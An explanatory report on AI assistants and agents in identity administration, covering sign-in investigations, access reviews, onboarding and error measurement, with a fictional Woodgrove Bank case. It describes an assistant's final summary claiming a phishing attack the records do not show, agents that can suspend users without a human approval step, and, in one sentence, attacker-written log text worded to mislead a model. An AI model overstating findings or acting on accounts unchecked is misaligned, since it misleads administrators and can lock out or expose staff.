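# AI assistants in identity administration: reliability and oversight in user investigation, access review and onboarding

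## What does an identity administrator do, and what has been handed to AI?

Identity administrators create accounts for the people in an organisation, grant and remove their access to its systems, and check what happens on those accounts. Many organisations use a cloud identity service for this, such as Microsoft Entra or Okta. Each customer of such a service has a tenant, which is its own directory of users, groups, applications and policies, and identity administrators manage it. In larger organisations, they share part of the job with a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and investigates alerts.

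In the last few years, the vendors of these services have added AI to them. An AI assistant, which vendors often call a copilot, uses a large language model to answer an administrator's questions in ordinary language. An AI agent also uses a language model, but it chooses and carries out several steps itself, such as searching a log or changing an account, with or without approval at each step. Administrators use both to investigate suspicious sign-ins, prepare decisions about who keeps which access, and onboard new staff.

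### From hiring to departure

When a payroll clerk joins a company, her onboarding starts with an account, a directory record of her name, department and manager. An administrator, or a workflow an administrator configured, then issues her credentials, such as a password and a second factor like an app on her phone. The account alone gives her access to very little. Most of her access comes from groups. Membership in the payroll group, for example, lets her open the payroll application and its folders. In Entra, an administrator can also bundle the groups and applications for a job into an access package, which the clerk or her manager then requests as a whole.

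Administrative power comes separately, through role assignments. Each assignment grants a named set of permissions, such as resetting other people's passwords. Suppose the clerk takes on some support duties after two years and needs that permission. Under least privilege, the rule that a person or program holds only the permissions its task needs, she should not hold it all the time. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) describes Privileged Identity Management (PIM), the service Entra customers use to make such access temporary. The clerk becomes eligible for the role and activates it for a limited time when she has a password to reset. The organisation can require an approval, a second factor or a written reason before the role is activated.

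Each time she signs in, the service records the time, place, device, application and result in the sign-in log. It also applies the tenant's Conditional Access policies, which are Entra's rules for allowing a sign-in, blocking it or adding requirements based on user, device, place or risk. One morning the log shows a successful sign-in from a country where she has never worked, forty minutes after one from the office. Detection software marks her as a risky user, meaning that someone else may be using her account. An administrator has to find out whether a thief has her password or she has switched on a VPN, which makes her traffic appear to come from elsewhere. The administrator reads the surrounding sign-ins, compares devices and perhaps phones her, then either dismisses the flag or resets her credentials.

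Some months later her manager receives an access review, a periodic check in which a responsible person confirms or removes each user's access. Some of her access will be left over from old duties, since people ask for access when they need it but have little reason to ask for its removal. When she resigns, somebody must disable her account, end her open sessions and remove her from groups and roles. It is easy to miss a step, and if the account stays active, she is no longer there to notice a stranger using it. SailPoint, a company that sells software for governing access, now offers a product that looks for dormant accounts, partly offboarded people and access with no owner, according to Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation*.

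Much of this work is dull. Okta says that a quick account lookup takes several clicks, a bulk assignment takes a one-off script, and each extract from the system log takes a hand-built filter. Microsoft makes a similar complaint about manual investigations and cites its own report for the year to June 2024, which counted more than 600 million identity attacks a day. Both companies have an interest in making these points because they sell tools for this work, and an attack count that large includes many failed attempts. But the chores are real, and AI tools now do them.

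### What a mistake costs

Nearly every decision in the clerk's story is about whether to leave access in place or remove it, and either choice can be a mistake. An intruder who still has access to the clerk's account can read salary data, change the bank details on a payslip and write to her colleagues in her name. Stolen credentials are a common way in, and credential abuse accounts for 39% of breaches, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report as cited by SC Media.

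Delays in reviewing flags also carry risk. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign (an attempt to trick people into giving up their sign-ins) that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes. A comparable campaign a year earlier took about fourteen days to run its course. This is one example from a vendor, and it counts users who were targeted, not those who were compromised. Still, an administrator who reviews a flag a few hours after it appears would be late for a campaign that fast.

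If the real clerk is locked out, she loses a morning and the help desk has to take a call. On the wrong day of the month, the lockout delays everybody's pay. The damage is much greater if the only administrator on duty is locked out during an attack, or if a faulty policy shuts out the whole staff at once. Vendors evidently take this risk seriously. When Microsoft's newest identity agent recommends a policy requiring phishing-resistant sign-in for privileged users, it exempts the emergency-access accounts, which an organisation keeps for when nobody else can sign in. The policy starts in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done without enforcing it (Microsoft, 2026).

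The relative harm of locking out a legitimate user and leaving an intruder in an account depends on the user and the situation. Suspending a finance director for half an hour does far less harm than an intruder with her authority to approve payments. But locking out a nurse who needs patient records in the middle of the night may well do more harm than an intruder using the nurse's account.

### Counting the errors

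Researchers who test AI investigators count two kinds of mistakes. A false negative is a real attack judged harmless, and a false positive is harmless activity judged an attack. Suppose an assistant examines 200 flagged accounts, and thieves control 20 of them. If the assistant judges 25 accounts compromised and is right about 15 of them, it has made 10 false positives and 5 false negatives.

| | Judged compromised | Judged harmless |
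|---|---|---|
| Really compromised (20) | 15 | 5 (false negatives) |
| Really harmless (180) | 10 (false positives) | 170 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real cases that the assistant found: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

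F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. An assistant that called all 200 accounts compromised would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 about 0.18.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most accounts are harmless. The assistant in the example classifies 185 of 200 accounts correctly, or 92.5%. A program that called every account harmless would classify 180 correctly, or 90%, but would find no intruders.

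F1 also has a weakness, because it gives both errors the same weight. Suppose a more cautious assistant flags only 16 of the 200 accounts, 12 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is again 0.67. But it misses eight intruders where the bolder assistant missed five, and it wrongly flags four workers where the bolder one wrongly flagged ten. Which assistant an organisation should prefer depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which F1 doesn't take into account.

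Precision also depends on how rare attacks are. Give the bolder assistant 2,000 accounts with the same 20 thieves among them, and let it make errors at the same rates as before. It still finds 15 intruders, but the false positives rise from 10 to 110 and precision drops to 0.12. A trial on a set of cases with many attacks in it can therefore make a tool look far more precise than it will be on an ordinary Tuesday. (For an access review the arithmetic is the same, with access that ought to go in place of a compromised account.)

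### Inside the console or connected from outside

Microsoft defines an AI agent as a language model with domain knowledge, "an ability to act, and guardrails". The ability to act should distinguish an agent from an assistant, but a product's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it can act. SailPoint calls its Harbor Pilot an agent, although much of its work is answering questions, while Microsoft's Security Copilot, whose name suggests an assistant, can activate an administrative role.

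Some assistants are built into the administration console. Security Copilot opens from the menu bar of the Entra admin center, and Microsoft says administrators can ask it about subjects including users, groups, roles, sign-in and audit logs, risky users and access reviews. If an answer runs to more than ten items, the administrator can open the full list and see the address of the query that produced it, and so check the answer. That feature is in preview and handles only simple requests, such as a list of everyone in the sales department. A question that combines several kinds of data, such as which risky applications hold high privileges, gets a summary in the chat without the underlying list. Harbor Pilot is likewise built into SailPoint's main product, which the company reworked and renamed Human Fabric in August 2026 (SailPoint, *The definitive identity security solution*, 2026).

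An organisation can instead connect a general-purpose assistant to its directory. Okta supports this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants call outside tools and data sources. As Okta describes it, an administrator types a request into a client program such as the code editor VS Code, and the client connects a language model to Okta's Managed MCP Server. The server runs the operation in the directory only after it has verified the session, checked the connection's permissions and compared every input with a fixed format. It then removes surplus fields from the result before sending it back.

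Those permissions, which Okta calls scopes, limit what the assistant can do regardless of the rank of the person using it. In Okta's example, a super admin whose client has read-only scopes can view policies through the server but cannot change them. Okta also publishes an open-source version that customers install themselves, and lists creating, deactivating and deleting users among its functions.

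The two designs require different evidence. With a built-in assistant, the vendor chooses the model and the tools together, so a trial of the product gives some indication of what a customer will get, at least until the vendor changes the model. With a connected assistant, the result depends on which model the customer has attached. Okta's server will drop a malformed request, but it will accept a correctly formatted request to suspend the wrong person if the scopes allow it.

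### Four levels of delegation

An organisation can hand a task to AI at four levels. The tool may summarise, gathering log entries or group memberships from which a person draws conclusions. It may recommend a decision, with reasons, which a person then carries out or ignores. It may make a change after a person approves it. Or it may act alone, in which case people find out only if they check afterwards. A single product often works at different levels for different tasks.

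Security Copilot and Harbor Pilot mostly summarise information. Harbor Pilot can also submit access requests and draft workflows. In SailPoint's example, it drafts a workflow that deactivates people's access when they leave the sales team, and the administrator reviews the draft before putting it to use. Harbor Pilot displays its plan as it works through a request, and SailPoint warns customers that it can make mistakes, such as returning roles or entitlements when it cannot find the person being searched for.

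Several of Microsoft's Entra agents only make recommendations. According to Microsoft, the Access Review Agent saves its recommendations under its own directory account, called an agent identity, while the final decision is submitted under the human reviewer's identity. The Identity Risk Management Agent, in preview as of June 2026, analyzes up to 100 risky users per run and proposes a remedy for each. Microsoft says an administrator must approve every suggestion, automatic remediation is not available, and the agent's summaries may be incomplete or incorrect.

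Microsoft Perception goes further, with a platform on which agents work in teams: red agents probe for weaknesses, blue agents sort and investigate alerts, and green agents reduce exposure. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play*, gave 3 August as the start of its preview, three years after Microsoft introduced Security Copilot. Microsoft made it generally available in November. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, that release included four blue agents and one reconnaissance agent, with integrations still in preview. The part closest to identity administration, the Identity Risk Reduction Agent, is also in public preview. It looks for users left unprotected by existing sign-in policies and recommends new policies, which Perception creates once an administrator approves them.

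The approval step is harder to identify when a person initiates the change. According to Microsoft, a user can tell Security Copilot what she wants to do, and it works out the least privileged role for the task, checks whether she is eligible for it and activates it through PIM. Her request serves as the approval, although she may not know which role she will receive. However, she can only receive a role that somebody has already made her eligible for.

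Okta (2026) reports that AI agents have been able to use its server since 11 November 2026 to suspend and unlock users, reset their sign-in factors and change the rules that assign people to groups. The request process Okta describes has no separate step for human approval, so the agent acts alone unless the client program or the customer's own procedures require confirmation.

Other products act on their own within limits set by the vendor or customer. The Conditional Access Optimization Agent checks a tenant's policies every 24 hours. It can create new policies by itself, but only in report-only mode, and needs approval to change existing ones. In Perception, playbooks (prepared sequences of agent work) can start automatically when an incident meets conditions set by the customer, though Business Standard reports that people must approve high-impact actions.

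Even so, a verdict can matter as much as an action. Microsoft says that Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue in Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product, and that deeper investigation then focuses on the threats confirmed by triage. The 80% figure measures how many alerts the agent can handle, not how often it is right. If the agent wrongly calls an attack harmless, the attack may never reach the deeper investigation.

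Okta and SailPoint both advertise products that can remove access without human involvement. SC Media describes an Okta feature that detects unauthorised changes in access and revokes the permissions in real time. Help Net Security describes a range of settings in SailPoint's product, from a one-click fix that disables an account to fully automated enforcement. Neither outlet explains how much of this relies on a language model and how much on fixed rules, though the two could fail in different ways.

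SailPoint's chief product and technology officer, Chandra Gnanasambandam, defends automation on grounds of speed, saying it is "a fantasy" that an administrator could review agents making 10,000 tool calls a second. That is a fair point about software monitoring other software, but it applies less easily to the payroll clerk, whose account comes up for suspension perhaps once in her career. A person usually has time to look at her case first, unless the attack is one of those that spread in 85 minutes.

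## How does an AI assistant investigate a sign-in or a risky user?

An AI assistant has to look up sign-in data because its language model doesn't contain a tenant's recent activity. When an administrator asks about a payroll clerk's strange sign-in, the assistant turns the question into a query, runs it against the directory or the log store, and writes an answer from the results. An investigation is a series of these queries, and a mistake in any one of them can reach the final summary, where it will read as fluently as the correct findings.

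### From a question to an answer

Microsoft describes the steps for its MCP Server for Enterprise, which connects a general-purpose assistant to Entra. In its example, an administrator asks how many users the tenant has.

1. The model reads the question and the chat so far, works out what the administrator wants, and calls a search tool on the server.
2. The tool converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for similar entries in a catalogue of sample queries. It returns "count total number of users" and "count guest users", among others.
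3. The model picks the sample that fits best and fills in the details. Here it picks a request to count all users through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud data.
4. The model calls a second tool to run the request. The server checks the request against the administrator's own privileges and the permissions that the client program holds.
5. The server forwards the request to Graph and returns the data.
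6. The model turns the data into a sentence: "There are 10,930 users in the directory."

The process depends on the model's judgement at the first, third and last steps. If the model had picked the guest-user query, Graph would have returned a correct count of guests, but this would not have answered the administrator's question. She can catch this error because the response also shows the tools the model called and the Graph request it ran (Microsoft lists both). A third tool lets the model look up which properties a user or group record has before it writes a request.

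The server works only with delegated permissions, so the assistant can read only the logs that the signed-in user can read. In August 2026 the server was still in preview and read-only, according to Entra Diff's *Howto Analyze Provisioning Logs* (2026), a page on a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. An administrator who wants to reset a password after an investigation has to do it elsewhere.

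Security Copilot, the assistant inside the Entra console, works in much the same way. According to Microsoft, it has ready-made skills, such as Get Entra Risky Users and Get Audit Logs, instead of a catalogue of samples, and it also takes on the user's permissions. Okta's managed server first selects a tool that suits the request, then looks for the right action within it. For a question about sign-ins, the tool is query_syslog, which searches the system log.

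But Okta's server can also change accounts, so a misread request can do damage. When Okta (2025) introduced the open-source version, one of its sample requests was "Deactivate all users who tried to log in within the last 30 minutes." Taken literally, that includes everyone who logged in successfully, and quite possibly the administrator who typed the request. The writer presumably meant failed attempts, but those would also include people who mistyped a password.

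### How often is the query right?

*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) tests a system called Sieve, which gives a language model examples of a log's message formats and has it turn a question into a short program. The program then searches the whole log without using the model again, so an analyst can read the code and rerun it with the same result.

The researchers tested Sieve on 133 security questions about five kinds of logs. They measured its performance with F1, which compares the rows the program returned with the correct rows. Sieve averaged 0.973 on the 80 simple questions, which involved retrieving certain records or fields. It averaged 0.905 on the 53 complex questions, which required counting or comparing records over time, such as finding users who logged in from two addresses within a minute.

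The researchers compared Sieve with quick scripts they wrote themselves, imitating what an analyst might produce in under ten minutes. The scripts did about as well as Sieve on simple questions, but on complex ones their average error was 0.34, against 0.10 for Sieve. That's a good result, though an experienced analyst with a library of saved queries might do better than the scripts did.

Some of the remaining errors are hard to notice. A program can record a failed login in several wordings, and the log of SSH, a remote-login service, had 98 message formats. A query that looks for only one wording runs without an error but returns too few records.

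*Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine models could turn 230 questions from a Microsoft dataset into Kusto Query Language (KQL), which analysts use to search Microsoft's security logs. With no help, GPT-4o wrote valid KQL 97% of the time, but only 27% of its queries used columns that exist in the tables they searched. Giving it table layouts and a few examples raised the second figure to 88%. The researchers' best system, in which a small model drafts the query and a larger one repairs it, reached 91%.

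A query can pass that test and still look for the wrong thing, so the researchers also compared each query with a reference query:

| Best system, 230 questions | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Valid KQL | 0.987 |
| Uses columns that exist | 0.906 |
| Reads the right tables | 0.659 |
| Filters on the same columns as the reference | 0.537 |
| Filters for the same values as the reference | 0.562 |

The last two scores probably understate the system's performance, since an extra condition lowers them even when it does no harm. The second score overstates it. None of the five scores compares the records the two queries would return, so the share of questions the system answered correctly is unknown.

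The newest model in the test was GPT-5, and later models may well do better. Neither study covers Entra's sign-in log, which is a larger gap for identity work. Luo and colleagues used logs from servers and network services, and Muzammil and colleagues used tables from Defender.

*Testing the MCP Server for Enterprise* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an administrator's informal test of Microsoft's server on his own Entra tenant. The assistant correctly counted the SharePoint sites connected to Teams and gave a reasonable summary of where guest accounts came from. When he asked which E5 licence holders weren't making full use of their licences, it replied with a script that didn't work, partly because it contained a command from a version that Microsoft replaced in July 2023. He concluded that the preview wasn't ready for serious work.

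This was one person's test of an early build. When a script fails, the administrator at least knows that something is wrong, but a query that filters on the wrong column can return no rows and no error. If the administrator asked about suspicious sign-ins, the assistant may then report that there were none.

### A flagged account at Woodgrove Bank

Microsoft has published a scenario that shows how an analyst can combine these queries. Natasha, a security analyst at the fictional Woodgrove Bank, receives an alert that her colleague Karita is a risky user. She asks Security Copilot about Karita's account, risk detections and sign-ins, then about the audit log (the record of changes in the directory), Karita's groups and finally the tenant's logging settings. Microsoft supplies the questions but not the answers, so the records below are invented.

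She starts with Karita's details, including whether the account is enabled, when the password last changed, and which devices and authentication methods it has. She also asks for the object ID, the account's permanent identifier, which is worth using in every later query. The bank may employ two Karitas, and a search by email address would miss passwordless sign-ins for which the log shows an identifier in place of the username, as it can. Microsoft's own text contains a wrong-user error of this kind in its last step, where the analyst filters the logs by the user ID of someone called John.

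Natasha's permissions may also limit the answers she gets. According to the scenario, the Security Reader role is enough for all of this. But Microsoft elsewhere lists User Administrator as the role for questions about users, and that role can change accounts as well as read them. If the assistant lists no groups for Karita, Natasha should check her own role before concluding that Karita has none.

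The question of which logs the tenant collects comes at the end of the scenario, but it belongs near the beginning. Microsoft says Entra keeps activity logs for between 7 and 30 days, depending on the licence. Connecting an assistant through MCP doesn't extend this, at least for provisioning logs, which record account changes passed between Entra and other systems, according to Entra Diff's *How to analyze the Microsoft Entra provisioning logs* (2026). If the trouble began six weeks ago, the assistant will find no records from that week. Natasha can ask for the date of the oldest record in each log and treat anything earlier as unknown.

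### When did it happen?

Natasha next asks for Karita's risk level, risk history and detections. The assistant replies that Karita has been at high risk since 11:30 on Tuesday 9 June because of a sign-in from Singapore. Another detection system set that level, and the assistant adds no new evidence by repeating it, so Natasha still has to look at the sign-in.

For risky sign-ins, the TimeGenerated log field holds the time of detection. The sign-in happened at 08:47, so an assistant that confuses the two times will start looking for the intruder's actions almost three hours late. To avoid this, Natasha has to take the activity time from the sign-in event.

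People make this mistake as well. In *Accelerating the Anomalous Sign-Ins detection with Microsoft Entra ID and Security Copilot*, Abdelaal and Medina (2025), who both work for Microsoft, published a query that looks for users who appear in two distant places within a few hours. The query compares TimeGenerated values, so it measures the hours between detections rather than between sign-ins. It also looks for both sign-ins in the table of risk events. Karita's sign-in at the office that morning was ordinary and never entered that table, so the query would find no pair and miss her. The units also seem to be wrong. KQL's distance function returns metres, but the template labels its threshold as kilometres, so the suggested value of 5,000 would mean five kilometres. An assistant could run this query, get no error message and summarise the result.

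### Two sign-ins, 43 minutes apart

Natasha then asks for the sign-ins themselves. The table shows Karita's sign-in at the Leeds office and two versions of the record from Singapore, one in which she is using a VPN and one in which a thief has taken over her session.

| | Leeds, 08:04 UTC | Singapore, 08:47 UTC: VPN | Singapore, 08:47 UTC: stolen session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ID | S-41 | S-41 | S-41 |
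| Type | Interactive, second factor completed | Non-interactive | Non-interactive |
| Device ID | Karita's bank laptop | Karita's bank laptop | Blank |
| Browser and system | Edge on Windows | Edge on Windows | Chrome on Linux |
| Network | The office | The bank's VPN provider | A hosting company |
| Result | Success | Success | Success |

In a non-interactive sign-in, a program renews its access without asking the user for anything. Log Analytics, where many tenants keep their logs for longer searches, stores these sign-ins in a separate table from interactive ones. A query that reads only the interactive table would return the Leeds record but nothing from Singapore, so Karita would look fine. Natasha can find the error by checking which tables the query reads.

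Mixing time zones can make events appear in the wrong order. Log Analytics shows times in UTC, while the Entra admin center uses local time, which in Leeds in June is an hour ahead. If the assistant takes the Leeds sign-in from the admin center as 09:04 and the Singapore one from Log Analytics as 08:47, Singapore appears to come first, although the Leeds sign-in happened at 08:04 UTC. Natasha should ask for all times in UTC, with the name of the field each came from.

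Microsoft suggests prompts that list all sign-ins from the past 48 hours and failed sign-ins from the past seven days. Neither list would include an intruder's successful sign-in from three days ago. Natasha can ask for successful sign-ins over the full seven days, and look further back if the earliest one looks strange.

A list may also be incomplete because the service is busy. Entra Diff's *Access activity logs in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reproduces a warning, added by Microsoft in June 2026, that a query may show no results when Entra limits the number of requests, even if the same query worked earlier. Microsoft advises splitting the period into shorter pieces or searching a copy of the logs in Log Analytics. If a list is long and the console offers the full table behind the chat answer, Natasha can open it and compare the number of rows with the number in the summary.

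An empty result could mean that nothing happened, the logs have expired, the service refused the request or the query was wrong. One way to check is to have the query cover a sign-in that is known to have happened. Natasha knows that Karita signed in at the office this morning. If the query doesn't return that record, Natasha can't conclude from it that there was no sign-in from Singapore.

The opposite error is to count one event twice. When Entra identifies a risk in a sign-in, it publishes a second, nearly identical entry that includes the risk. An assistant that counts rows could report one sign-in from Singapore as two. The request ID shows whether the entries belong to the same event.

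### VPN, travel or theft?

Leeds and Singapore are about 10,900 kilometres apart, so Karita could not have travelled between them in 43 minutes. If the sign-ins had been 15 hours apart, she might have made the trip, and Natasha would check whether Karita's laptop had stopped appearing in Leeds and whether the bank recognised the device in Singapore.

The session ID narrows the remaining explanations. Microsoft says that Entra creates this ID when a person signs in interactively, and that every token from that sign-in inherits it. A token is a digital pass that a program presents instead of asking for the password again. A thief with only Karita's password would have had to sign in separately, creating a new session ID. Both records show S-41, so either Karita's own laptop is reaching Entra through Singapore or somebody has copied a token or cookie from it.

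The device ID usually helps to distinguish a stolen token from legitimate use, but it isn't proof. A blank ID is suspicious here because the session began on a registered laptop. A matching ID doesn't rule out theft, because the token contains the device ID and a thief may copy both. The browser and operating system are useful clues, but an intruder can fake them.

An assistant that sees only the log also can't tell whether the sign-in came through the bank's VPN, unless somebody has given it a list of the VPN's addresses. Natasha can ask the network team, and she can phone Karita on a number the bank held before that morning. Natasha can dismiss the flag if Karita turned on a VPN at 08:45, the bank's VPN provider owns the address, and the laptop details match. In the other version, Karita says she has been in a meeting since 09:30 local time and knows nothing about a sign-in from Singapore.

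### What the intruder did, and could do

In the stolen-session version, the audit log shows that somebody registered a new phone for Karita's second factor at 09:12 UTC. Microsoft's sample prompt covers 72 hours of audit records, which is enough in this case. In Microsoft's demonstration of a compromised account, a user called Michael entered the at-risk state on 19 May, but the new phone on his account dated from 15 May, so an analyst who looked back 72 hours from the flag would have missed it. The better starting point is the last time everybody agrees the account was sound.

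The directory audit log doesn't necessarily show who added the phone to Karita's account. Its IP address field usually holds the address of the application that made the change, not the user's, so it may not support the claim that somebody in Singapore registered the phone. Microsoft's list of logs that carry session IDs also omits this log, but it includes Exchange Online's audit log, which covers email. Suppose the Exchange log shows a new rule on Karita's mailbox at 09:20 that hides messages containing the word "invoice", with session ID S-41. That ID ties the rule to the suspect session, though some grouped Exchange entries lack session IDs. The phone is still only strongly suspected until Karita says that it isn't hers.

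Natasha now asks which groups Karita belongs to, who owns the Finance Department group and what roles it has. She needs the answers to judge how much damage the thief can do. A query for direct memberships leaves out groups that Karita belongs to through another group, and a query for active roles leaves out roles she is only eligible for. Microsoft says Security Copilot can list both active and eligible roles, but Natasha should check that it did.

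Suppose Karita holds no active role but is eligible to become a User Administrator. The bank requires a second factor to activate that role, and the thief has just registered a phone that can supply it. An answer that Karita "has no administrative roles" would describe her current access correctly but badly understate the risk, because the thief could now activate the role.

### The summary and the response

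At the end, Natasha asks for a summary, and the assistant writes: "Karita's password was stolen in a phishing attack. The attacker signed in from Singapore, registered a new phone and created a mailbox rule." The records support only part of this plausible account. They contain no mention of phishing, and the shared session ID points to a stolen session rather than a stolen password. Records link the Singapore sign-in and the mailbox rule to the suspect session, but the audit log doesn't show that the attacker registered the phone.

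Natasha can find these problems by asking for the record behind each sentence, with its time and identifier, and opening the records herself. Any sentence without one is a guess. She shouldn't accept the assistant's assurance that it has checked, because the same model would be writing the assurance. (Some of the text in a log may also come from the attacker, who can word it to mislead the model.)

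People overstate these findings too. In the demonstration with Michael, the presenter says his account was "definitely compromised" after the assistant reports an attempt to access a token and sign-in attempts from a known malicious address. She knew about the compromise before she began, but the reported attempts alone do not show that the attacker got in.

The guess about the password could lead to the wrong response, because resetting Karita's password would not remove the new phone or the mailbox rule. If the session was stolen, Natasha should have somebody with the necessary role end all of Karita's sessions and revoke her tokens first, then reset the password, remove the phone and delete the rule. Natasha can then search the Teams and SharePoint logs for S-41 to see which files the thief opened and what messages he posted in Karita's name.

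Microsoft's Identity Risk Management Agent runs a shorter version of this investigation without being prompted. It finds users who have newly entered the at-risk state and bases its recommendations on their risky sign-ins and detections. Microsoft says a run on 100 users can take 10 to 15 minutes. The agent can also store an administrator's preferred remedies and apply them in later runs, but an instruction to favour password resets, given after one case, could affect its advice on a later stolen session. Administrators should reread those instructions when the advice looks too uniform.

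The agent can also miss someone because it covers at most 100 users per run. If the bank has 130 risky users after a phishing campaign, at least 30 will get no recommendation from that run. Natasha has to compare the agent's results with the full list of risky users before she treats any user without a recommendation as safe.

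## How is AI used to review access and to onboard people?

At Woodgrove Bank, Natasha had to find out who was using Karita's account. In an access review, the reviewer usually assumes that the owner is using the account and decides whether the owner should keep access. An administrator who onboards a new employee makes much the same decision in advance. AI tools can collect facts for both decisions, mostly from the sign-in log and the directory, but neither source records what access a person needs.

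### Who holds which role?

A role review begins with a list of who holds each administrative role and who is eligible to activate it. Prakash (2025), in *What's New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?*, suggests prompts for Security Copilot that find a user's roles or the users with a given role. Most of these prompts cover either active or eligible assignments, so an administrator needs two prompts to see both.

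Besides Entra roles, users can hold roles that control Azure resources, such as virtual machines and databases, and roles defined by individual applications. In late 2026 Microsoft began previews that show users their active and eligible Azure roles in one place and let administrators make application roles temporary through PIM. A reviewer who asks only about Entra roles could still miss a permanent grant of control over a database.

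To find excess access, a tool has to compare the list with something, such as a record of what the organisation meant to grant. Gerke's *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle* describes an Entra feature, drift detection, that compares intended with actual permissions every day and reports excess and missing ones. The reports can't be more accurate than the organisation's record of what it intended.

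AppGate, which sells network access software, has a product that compares the access people have with what they use. Help Net Security's *AppGate Optimizer helps teams narrow access without disrupting users* (2026) describes how the product examines which computers and network ports people reach with each grant of access. The product recommends removing access to the unused ones, replacing broad VPN-style access with access to particular applications, and retiring grants that nobody uses. An administrator sees the evidence before applying a change. According to the announcement, narrowing access without reliable usage data can break legitimate work.

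Even reliable usage data can mislead a reviewer, because it doesn't show whether someone still needs their access. If a payroll officer opens the tax-filing application for one week each April, the log in November shows about seven months without use, although she will need the application again in spring. An emergency-access account may go unused for years and still be needed. A man who moved from payroll to marketing may still read salary files every day, even though he should have lost that access. Somebody who understands the work has to tell these cases apart.

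These comparisons don't require a language model, which is more useful for answering questions about the review itself. Microsoft says administrators can ask Security Copilot who approved a user's access, which reviewers made no decisions, and where reviewers overrode an AI recommendation.

### The Access Review Agent

Microsoft went further with the Access Review Agent, which it released as a public preview in September 2025. *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* (Bawa, 2025) presented it as help for reviewers who face long lists with little context and end up approving everything. After feedback from customers, Microsoft decided not to make the agent generally available and scheduled the preview to be removed on 27 March 2026. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (Entra Diff, 2026) shows that Microsoft deleted the agent from its list of Entra agents on 1 April.

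Microsoft says it wants to use what it learned in its ordinary access reviews. The design also deserves attention because Microsoft documented which part of the work the language model did:

1. An administrator marked a review for the agent to process.
2. Once a day, the agent looked for marked reviews and gathered information about each user in them.
3. A deterministic score, meaning one that always gives the same result for the same inputs, produced a recommendation to approve or deny.
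4. A language model turned the inputs into a short justification.
5. The reviewer read the justification in Microsoft Teams, asked the agent questions and made the final decision.

Microsoft lists seven signals behind the score: whether the user has signed in, whether their account is enabled, whether their employment has ended, how close they are in the organisation to others with the same access, whether a job-change workflow has run for them in the past 30 days, earlier review decisions, and, for access packages, the history of requests and approvals.

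According to the documentation, a fixed formula made each recommendation and the language model then explained it. In the announcement, Bawa credits the agent with "human-like reasoning" about role changes and unusual access, which a buyer could easily take to mean that the model weighed each person's case.

This division makes the recommendation easier to test. An administrator can change one input for a test user, such as the employment end date, and see whether the recommendation changes. But a good explanation is not evidence of a good score, because a language model can describe the inputs clearly and accurately even if they are out of date or have little to do with the person's job.

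Asking the agent to explain itself wouldn't help much either. In the Teams conversation, the model worked from the recommendation and justification it already had, so it could rephrase its reasons but not add facts from outside the directory.

### A good explanation of a poor signal

The signal about closeness in the organisation shows how this can go wrong. Ordinary Entra reviews use it too, where it is called user-to-group affiliation. Microsoft says the system calculates each person's average distance in the reporting structure from the other members of a group and recommends denying access to anyone unusually far away.

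In Microsoft's example, Debby, Irwin and Emily work in the Cosmetics division and belong to a group called Fresh Skin. Phil also belongs to the group but works in Personal Care. Distance could be measured as the number of steps along the reporting lines. If the three Cosmetics employees share a manager, each would be two steps from the others, one up to the manager and one down. If Phil's manager and theirs report to the same director, Phil would be four steps from each of the three.

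Average distance for Phil = (4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 4

Average distance for Debby = (2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7

The system recommends removing Phil. A language model might then write, "Phil works in Personal Care, while the other members of Fresh Skin work in Cosmetics. His access appears to be left over from an earlier role." This may be right, but Phil could be a chemist who tests products for both divisions, or he could have moved to Cosmetics last week while the directory still names his old manager. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) stressed that the recommendations depend on accurate directory records when Microsoft introduced the signal. A reviewer who doubts the recommendation should check when Phil's record last changed and ask his manager what he does.

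The signal can also miss excess access that a whole team shares. If all ten people in a department kept access to a system after a project ended, the score would not flag any of them, because none differs much from the others.

Earlier decisions create a similar problem. If a reviewer approved Phil's access in spring without checking it, that approval could count in his favour in the autumn score. The justification might then include "a reviewer previously confirmed this access", which is accurate but gives the reviewer no new reason to keep the access.

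The preview also could not review Entra roles, Azure roles or groups managed through PIM, so it left out much of the most powerful access. It handled up to 35 decisions per review and worked only in English. Each reviewer needed an additional role, Security Copilot Contributor, which also gave access to Security Copilot outside Teams. The reviewer's own permissions still limited what data they could see there. The agent's recommendation for a person could differ from the one in Microsoft's ordinary review portal.

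At launch, the agent also ran under the identity of the administrator who first activated it, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Gets AI-Powered Tool to Streamline Access Decisions*. Microsoft later gave the agent its own identity.

### Thirty days without a sign-in

Microsoft's ordinary access reviews include a simpler rule that administrators can turn on. The system then recommends denying access to anyone who hasn't signed in to the tenant in the past 30 days.

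| Member | Last sign-in | Does the rule recommend denial? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina, on parental leave since 1 July | 30 June, 63 days ago | Yes | Suspend access until she returns |
| Tom, whose account an intruder uses daily | 31 August | No | Investigate and end the intruder's sessions |
| Leah, who moved to marketing in May | 31 August | No | Remove payroll access |

The recommendation for Amina makes some sense, because she doesn't need to open payroll files while she is on leave and might not notice if a thief used her account. But if the reviewer removes her from the group permanently, somebody has to remember to add her back. The organisation could avoid this by recording her leave in its personnel system and using a fixed rule to suspend and restore her access on the right dates.

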